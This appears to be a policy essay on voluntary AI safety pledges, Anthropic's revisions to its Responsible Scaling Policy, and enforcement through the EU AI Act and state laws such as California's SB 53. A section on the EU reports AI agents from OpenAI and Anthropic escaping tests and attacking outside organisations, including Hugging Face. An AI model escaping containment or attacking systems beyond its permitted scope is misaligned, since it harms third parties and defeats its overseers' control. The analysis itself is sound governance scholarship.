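The Seoul commitments were more demanding. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed them at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. If safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

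*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policies, does not mention a coming law and has no clause that ends the commitments once one passes. Neither of the summit's hosts was in a strong position to threaten the companies. Britain's government had said it was in no hurry to regulate, and South Korea had little leverage over developers in California beyond their sales in Korea. So the companies made their strictest promise to governments that posed less of a threat than Washington had the year before.

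One explanation is that the promise was not new for the leading companies. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days before the announcement. The signatories could also change their approach later if they explained why.

The companies' reactions to California's SB 1047 are more revealing. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan and follow it, and let the state's attorney general sue those that broke the rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed the Seoul pledges, opposed the bill in the summer of 2024. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic was more favourable after legislators amended the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

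Some signatories were willing to promise a safety plan but not to let a prosecutor enforce it. That fits the idea that they valued pledges as an alternative to a law. Their position on the bill can't explain the promises of 2023, because the bill did not exist yet.

### What the designers of safety frameworks wanted

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its chief executive explained it to the governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain that November (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). The policy sorts models into safety levels, each with an if-then rule. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place.

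Level 3, for example, began where a model could give practical help to somebody planning a catastrophe with biological or similar weapons. Anthropic would then have to protect the weights well enough that only a state could steal them, and only with significant effort. It would also have to ensure that the released model never gave such help, even to experts trying to extract it. Amodei thought this would require research breakthroughs. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, but promised to do so by the time it had a level 3 model.

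The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that companies could adopt voluntary policies quickly and that these would be a testbed for later regulation. Paul Christiano, who ran the center, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he did not consider voluntary adoption a substitute for regulation. Amodei said the same at the summit and called the policies a "prototype".

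Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, recalled in 2026 that he had hoped legislators could treat the companies' policies as a minimum and build on them if there was strong political will to reduce the risks. If political will was weak, he thought the policies might be the best anyone could get. Karnofsky has a stake in how people judge the policies. He disclosed in *We're not ready* in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. By 2026 he worked at Anthropic and was defending a new version of its policy that dropped the commitment to pause. But his account matches what the others wrote at the time.

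These hopes are nearly the opposite of the theory that companies make pledges to prevent a law. The designers expected pledges to make a law more likely, because they thought legislators would find it easier to require something that companies were already doing. In the terms used earlier, *p*₁ would be higher than *p*₀, and no company would adopt a framework to avoid regulation. But companies may have had reasons that the designers did not share, and some could have hoped that a framework would satisfy legislators.

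The frameworks' designers did not expect them to restrain the industry without government action. METR's proposal allowed a company to keep going when less careful competitors were rushing ahead, provided it had first pushed hard for regulation and openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky says a long voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

### Other reasons to make a promise

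Amodei offers the best evidence that founders and staff cared about the risk for its own sake. He spent 10–20% of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and a co-founder spent half of theirs. He thought this showed employees that the leadership was serious. If those were the three months before publication, the work began around June 2023, before the White House announcement but while officials were already negotiating with companies.

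Amodei also says, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences. No American legislature was threatening chatbot developers then, so this looks like costly restraint without a shadow of hierarchy. But the only evidence for the motive is Amodei's own account, given years later, and the delay was a private decision, so Anthropic would not have broken a public promise by releasing the model earlier.

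Reputation probably explains why companies wanted a safety framework, but not why they would make it strict. Around the time of the Seoul summit, a forum commentator complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. People noticed instead that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. A company could therefore get most of the credit by publishing a weak plan.

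Rivalry may have helped spread the idea. Amodei wanted a "race to the top", and OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic, followed by Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments influenced the timing. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework in the week before the Seoul summit. An invitation to a summit is much milder pressure than a threat of law, and is closer to Mansbridge's idea of the state providing a place to negotiate.

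Some companies may have wanted regulation, at least of a certain kind. On the day of the White House announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed licences for the most powerful models and a national registry of high-risk systems. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told public radio that big, established companies like such arrangements because they can shape them to their benefit while newcomers have no say. This motive would lead companies to promise things they could already do but smaller competitors might struggle to do, as would the wish to head off a law.

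The White House commitments fit that description fairly well. In the July version, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. Companies had to report risks such as bias but did not have to eliminate them. The White House said it was "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing" (Good Morning America, 2023), but Bloomberg Government described the package as formalising and expanding some measures that major AI firms were already taking.

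### Did the companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

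The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%, though Apple had only five months. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. They suspect the commitments suited the first group's business practices better.

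The individual scores suggest that signing early mattered less than being a large developer with advanced models. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September signatories, although it had also lost most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024.

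| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models got the points anyway |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen described what their models could do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection met the test on trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
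| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nobody met the test on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Half the companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The study gives both figures, apparently because Palantir's score changed |

The low score for protecting weights may reflect secrecy more than neglect, because developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights and good reasons not to describe how. The score for rewarding outsiders who find flaws is more worrying, because a company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them.

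Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could score zero on the others and still be keeping its promises. Scores could also be too high, because the search covered everything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, including before it signed. There is also no baseline to show what signing changed. The companies' own accounts don't help much either. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues had already given it credit for that under public reporting.

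Companies did not keep their summit pledges much better. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). By late 2025, twenty companies had joined the Seoul pledge, but eight of them had not published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

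Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve published company frameworks against 65 criteria. They found the promises so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would score only 54%, three times the median. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes much of the weakness of the White House and Seoul pledges to their reliance on self-reporting without outside verification.

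Commercial interest explains the White House scores fairly well. Every company described what its models could do, which helps to sell them, and few did the things that bring in no customers. A threat of law could also explain part of the pattern. Rules for frontier AI would have fallen mainly on the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and those companies kept more of their pledges, much as the drug makers with the longest patents held their prices back most. But they also had the most advanced models and probably the most people to test them and write the reports. The study can't separate these explanations because it covers only January 2023 to December 2024, when Biden was president throughout.

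## What happened to those pledges when Washington turned against regulation?

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and developers no longer had to report their largest training runs and red-teaming results to the government. Three days later he signed a replacement instructing agencies to find and undo anything they had done under the old order that hindered American leadership in AI.

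Developers' expectations changed more than the law did. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it never finished the rule. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the revocation of Biden's order as reducing the outside constraint on developers, but that constraint had mostly been their expectation of future rules. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, so the threat of federal rules was already falling when Trump won in November.

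The threat of regulation fell further in 2025, as the executive threat weakened along with the legislative one. In February Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that worrying about safety would not win the future. In July the White House asked the Federal Trade Commission to review whether investigations it had begun under Biden held back innovation. In December the commission withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews.

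Washington also tried to remove the threat of regulation by the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Supporters later failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and asked his staff to draft a federal law overriding them. An order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still had to take California's AI rules seriously. But by the end of 2025 the federal law they could most reasonably expect was one that would shield them from state rules.

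If companies had made their pledges only out of fear of Congress, the expensive ones should have started to disappear.

### Frameworks that appeared after the turn

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, as Wildeford reported in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025). Google DeepMind revised its framework, and OpenAI reported on its earlier commitments. Meta, which had opposed California's SB 1047 only a few months before, promised to stop developing any model that reached its highest level of risk until it had reduced the danger.

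The frameworks published in February 2025 don't fit well with the view that companies make safety pledges only to prevent legislation, because federal legislation was no longer a threat. But the companies were carrying out a pledge they had made at Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework before the Paris summit. The frameworks are therefore better evidence about whether companies keep pledges than about why they make them. Nobody in Washington would have punished a company for missing the deadline, and the signatories that missed it faced no obvious consequences.

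The threat of regulation also remained in the EU. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, and the experts drafting the code of practice already planned to require a safety framework. A company with European customers would soon have had to write one anyway. G42 may have had a different motive, since it needed American permission to buy advanced chips.

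The frameworks also required little of companies. xAI published a draft that covered only its future models and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. The models of self-regulation imply that promises to write documents would outlast promises to stop work, so the Paris frameworks are a weak test of whether companies restrain themselves without the threat of regulation.

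Wildeford thought voluntary commitments carried an implicit threat that a company backing out could face public outrage and government action, but only if people and governments were paying attention. He also worried that companies make bold promises when the public is watching and drop them when the market changes.

His example was Google, which had promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise within weeks of Trump's inauguration, just before the Paris summit, citing competition and geopolitics. But fear of regulation had little to do with why Google made the pledge. It did so after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. The government was a potential customer for what Google had promised not to build, so any pressure from the state would have worked against the pledge.

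### Exceptions for careless rivals

Companies were also changing the conditions attached to their promises. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to press the US government for regulation.

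The second version took effect on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election, so the change of government cannot have caused it. The threat of legislation had recently fallen only in California, where Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 about two weeks earlier, and Anthropic had presumably been working on the revision for longer than that.

Google DeepMind added a similar warning in February 2025, saying that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. In April, OpenAI added a clause to its framework under which it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

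Clauses like these let one careless developer release several others from their promises. The clauses fit the earlier example of five developers, in which each would pay for safeguards if the rest did but had no reason to pay alone. A law that bound everyone would make the exceptions unnecessary. Companies that write them therefore probably don't expect such a law soon, and their immediate worry is competitors rather than the government.

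Anthropic made two smaller retreats in the spring of 2025. In March it dropped a promise, which Amodei had described to governments at Bletchley, to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had a model at the current one. On 14 May it narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. A forum post that day was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

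Anthropic (2026) calls the May revision minor in its public change log. The company argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. That may be right, but the company loosened the standard a week before it had to meet it, and no outside body could demand an explanation.

Still, the release of Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that a developer kept a demanding promise after the federal threat had faded. Anthropic's evaluators could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons, so the company put stricter safeguards in place, as its policy required. These included classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the old rule with pushing it to develop these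 safeguards. No federal agency would have objected if it had released the model without them.

This is only modest evidence against the strong form of the claim about compliance. Anthropic says it could afford the safeguards, and an attack planned with Claude would have hurt its reputation and exposed it to lawsuits regardless of federal policy.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

At Level 3, Anthropic could keep its promise and still release the model. That might not be possible at the higher levels, and version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise that would have applied in that case.

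Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly in the second group.

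| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay a model | Whenever its safeguards fall short, unless a rival is going ahead without equivalent ones | Only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | Required | Required |
| Protecting weights from most state-backed thieves | Required at the next level of danger | Recommended for the whole industry |
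| Planning for stronger safeguards | Required standards, largely undefined at higher levels | A public list of goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports when a model needs new safeguards, with public overviews | A public risk report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields such as weapons or AI itself. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and it will delay until it can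 too.

This leaves out the situation people worry about most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic promises to publish its assessment of the risk, but does not promise to stop.

The second situation resembles the bargain among the irrigators of Valencia, except that the irrigators had guards to catch cheats, while Anthropic has to judge the safety of models inside rival companies that have strong reasons to hide their weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged that competitors' safeguards are very hard to assess and described these conditional promises as signals of intent more than a solution to the problem.

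Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards and let the company lower them if others did not keep up. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and obliges Anthropic to raise them only if others do or if it is clearly ahead. Both rules could lead to the same behaviour in a race against careless rivals, but the old one would have required Anthropic to admit publicly that it was invoking an exception.

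### Three reasons

Anthropic's first reason was that the evidence of danger had turned out to be ambiguous. It had hoped that a model would clearly cross a threshold, giving it evidence to show other companies and governments. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were unclear, and such studies take so long that a more powerful model is available before they finish.

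The second reason was political. Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, leaving little federal interest in safety. It called this "an anti-regulatory political climate".

Finally, Anthropic said that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited the highest of five security levels proposed by RAND, an American research institute, which is meant to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND judged this level impossible at present and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining its own higher levels to be easy to reach, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

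The three reasons depend on one another. The old policy relied on dangerous capabilities causing alarm, alarm leading to government action, and that action binding competitors and helping with security. There was no alarm because there was no clear evidence, and without government action Anthropic would have had to stop alone.

Anthropic also argued more broadly that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

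Company executives emphasized competition to reporters. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to *Business Insider*, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company mentioned both heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

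### Did the political climate cause the change?

Karnofsky denied that it had prompted the revision. He wrote that the dim prospects for sufficient regulation were not news in February 2026, and that he supported the change mainly because it fixed design flaws. He thought the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause, possibly for years, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were below those thresholds, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

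Anthropic's log provides some support for this. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model could, the old rule required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

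Karnofsky's timeline helps his case less. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. But he had joined Anthropic full-time only that January, so the timing may have more to do with his job than with the White House. His defence of the new policy also relies on the political climate. He wrote that things might be different if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power, but that as things stood, a company that paused alone would look deluded and encourage its rivals.

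His denial seems to be about timing. The hostile climate did not suddenly persuade Anthropic to act in February 2026, but it did make the old rule harder to keep. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote more directly that the company was working out which firm commitments would be most useful in an environment "less promising than we'd expected for policy and coordination".

Anthropic says it restrained itself partly in the hope of getting a law that would also bind its competitors, which isn't quite the shadow of hierarchy. Whether companies fear a law or hope for one, we would expect their restraint to weaken as a law becomes less likely, so we can't tell from the weakening which motive was at work. The motive still matters to a government, because a credible threat may be enough if companies restrain themselves out of fear, but the government eventually has to pass the law if they are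 waiting for their rivals to be bound.

### Was it a broken promise?

On a strict reading, Anthropic did not break its old promise, because it replaced the promise before having to act on it. It had also always reserved the right to revise the policy.

Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the policy as binding. Its staff had told Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, more than a dozen times that it was. His comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that they presented it as an explicit commitment, in contrast to an earlier, vaguer assurance that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities. Karnofsky accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that the company was responsible for that impression.

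The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had benefited from this impression, because people had joined the company or stopped criticising it partly in the belief that it would pause. He quoted Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this could not have read the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never trusted the policy and asked others to update their views.

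Habryka nevertheless thought Anthropic was right to abandon the rule, which he called obviously unworkable given what the company was trying to do. But he wanted people to hold Anthropic to account for breaking its word. thezvi preferred an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release, but hated to see Anthropic give up commitments it had treated as damaging to break. He concluded that the company now had only statements of intent.

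Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because the second would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk its own models added. They had also doubted that Anthropic would actually pause. The existing safeguards stayed in place, and Williams and Freund knew of no other developer that explained in a structured way why it was going ahead with its models.

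They were concerned, though, that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and has to commission an outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances. They also worried that other companies might copy the retreat without copying the new reports. And they thought that if Anthropic believed it faced a collective action problem, it should be campaigning harder for regulation.

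If the promise to pause was never likely to hold, we can learn little from its removal about what the threat of regulation had been supporting. But the promise had given developers a reason not to release a dangerous model, because doing so would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. That reason was weaker in 2026 anyway, when regulators had less interest in acting on the scrutiny.

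### Competition and capability changed too

As the threat of federal regulation fell, other changes occurred that could have weakened the pledges by themselves. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed close to the best American models on many tests. American companies had more reason to fear that a competitor would overtake them if they paused. Anthropic's models had also become more capable, which brought them closer to the thresholds at which its promises would start to cost money.

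In the earlier example, an AI developer would pay up to 40 for safeguards to avoid regulation while the threat of a law was strong, but only 5 once the threat weakened. If the cost of keeping its promise meanwhile rises from 30 to 200, because the promise now means a long pause, the developer will drop it whether or not the threat has weakened. A promise can therefore collapse while the threat is falling without the weaker threat being the cause.

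Companies weakened promises to stop and kept or expanded promises to publish. A fading threat of regulation would produce this pattern, but so would growing competition, since a published report gives rivals much less of an advantage than a delayed model does. Publication was also no longer entirely voluntary. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's new risk reports contain broadly what California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already expected from developers.

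One could try the comparison that worked for drug prices and ask whether the companies with the most to fear from a law changed their behaviour the most. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, while Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against state rules. If companies had kept their pledges out of fear of regulation, Meta and OpenAI should have retreated furthest when that fear faded, but the most conspicuous retreat was Anthropic's. This is only weak evidence against the idea that companies were mainly trying to prevent a law, because Anthropic also had the most demanding promise to give up.

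The three weakened pledges had different histories. Google dropped its promise on weapons, but it had made that promise in response to staff protests. OpenAI made its pledge conditional on its rivals' behavior, a condition that Anthropic's pledge, written under Biden, already included. Anthropic's promise to pause originally had an exception, but the company now promises to pause only in exceptional cases. Meanwhile, companies that had never had a safety framework began publishing them. Voluntary safety therefore did not simply collapse once Washington lost interest, but the record gives some support to the narrower claim that companies struggle to keep demanding promises without the prospect of rules that bind everyone. Separating the effect of the regulatory threat from that of the race between companies would require a period in which the threat rose again while competition and capabilities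 kept growing.

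## Did other governments, courts or markets take Washington's place?

After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, a developer in San Francisco still faced legal pressure. It sold its models in Europe, California could regulate it, and anyone it harmed could sue. Whether these pressures could replace a federal threat depends on which decisions they affect. A penalty for misleading advertising may improve the advertising, but the strictest safety pledges were about whether to train or release a model. Their effect also depends on whether anyone uses these powers. Europe's carmakers, for example, had little to fear from a law that took ten years to arrive.

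Börzel and Risse's *Governance without a state* describes a dilemma in areas where the state is too weak to impose rules. These areas need self-regulation most, because the government provides so little, but self-regulation is least likely to emerge there, because the government is least able to threaten anybody. A foreign government or an international organisation can substitute for that threat by putting pressure on companies from outside. Companies may also regulate themselves because they fear their customers' reaction or feel bound by what people around them expect. Where the alternative is disorder, they may provide some order out of self-interest. In 2002, for example, the mining company Anglo American began giving its South African workers free HIV drugs, which public hospitals there were not yet offering, because it expected to lose much of its workforce to the disease.

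Unlike a weak state, the United States could have regulated AI developers in 2025 but chose not to. An unwilling government still poses some threat of regulation, because the next Congress may choose differently. But a strong government can also obstruct substitutes for its own regulation, which a weak one cannot do, and the Trump administration tried to obstruct them.

### Europe's first questions

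The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

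The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice gives them a way to meet these requirements that resembles the Seoul pledge. Signatories write a safety framework, decide which risks they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within those limits. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused and has to show that it meets the act's requirements another way. Signatories still set their own limits, but a regulator can now ask how they applied them.

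The Commission's AI Office soon sent its first requests for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

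That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three outside organisations during its own tests. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The AI Office questioned both companies because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had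 changed since.

It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore describes the case as a test of whether the act covers models that escape. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings that month or in January, and that officials might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests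 for information.

If the companies win that argument, the EU can act on the release of a model but has little power over what a developer trains and uses internally. If the Commission wins, it can also act on training and internal use, but only after something has gone wrong. A recall would apply only in the EU and would not affect model weights that people had already downloaded.

The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. That autumn, campaign groups and researchers complained to EU leaders, in a letter that Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

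### Turning a pledge into a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

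Williams and Freund point out that California's legislators built on the companies' own frameworks, as New York and the EU did, which is what METR had hoped for in 2023. The legislators therefore did not have to decide which tests a developer should run. A developer that skips a test it has described is now breaking the law, and a prosecutor has to prove only that the company did not do what it wrote.

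In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the required safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. A year earlier the accusation could have embarrassed OpenAI but would have given the state nothing to enforce. OpenAI's reply is also an example of how enforcement can reward companies for making vague commitments.

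The law does much less to stop a company from dropping a promise. A company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to meet its legal duties. It may do so for ordinary reasons, such as the format each law requires, but keeping two documents lets a company limit what it promises in the one that a prosecutor enforces.

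The penalty is small, too. If keeping a promise costs $30 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't make it worth keeping, even if a breach was certain to come out. The state could raise the total by counting several violations. Bad publicity might cost far more than the fine, but companies already faced that risk when they broke voluntary pledges.

Other states have followed with variations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The lawyer Jonathan Tam reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has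 focused on protecting whistleblowers and on how companies report risks internally.

The audits may matter most of these measures, because the first version of Responsible Care failed by letting chemical companies assess themselves. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test even if no employee reports it. But the auditor will check whether the company followed its own rules, and weak rules are easy to follow. None of these laws lets a state forbid a training run or block a release. They require the company to explain how it makes those decisions and then to act as it said it would.

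### What federal preemption would remove

The states can do this only as long as Congress lets them. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried, mostly without a statute, to preempt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal laws or orders. Trump's December 2025 order, which set up the task force to sue states, also cut off some broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is void where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

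These moves may have worked anyway. A Utah Republican proposed a bill much like California's, with public safety plans and incident reports, and a House committee approved it unanimously. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, after the Justice Department and xAI had sued but before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one. The lawsuits were not the only reason, since the original law had many critics in Colorado, including the governor who signed it. Still, federal pressure in these cases seems to have fallen on state legislatures rather than companies, and to have discouraged regulation.

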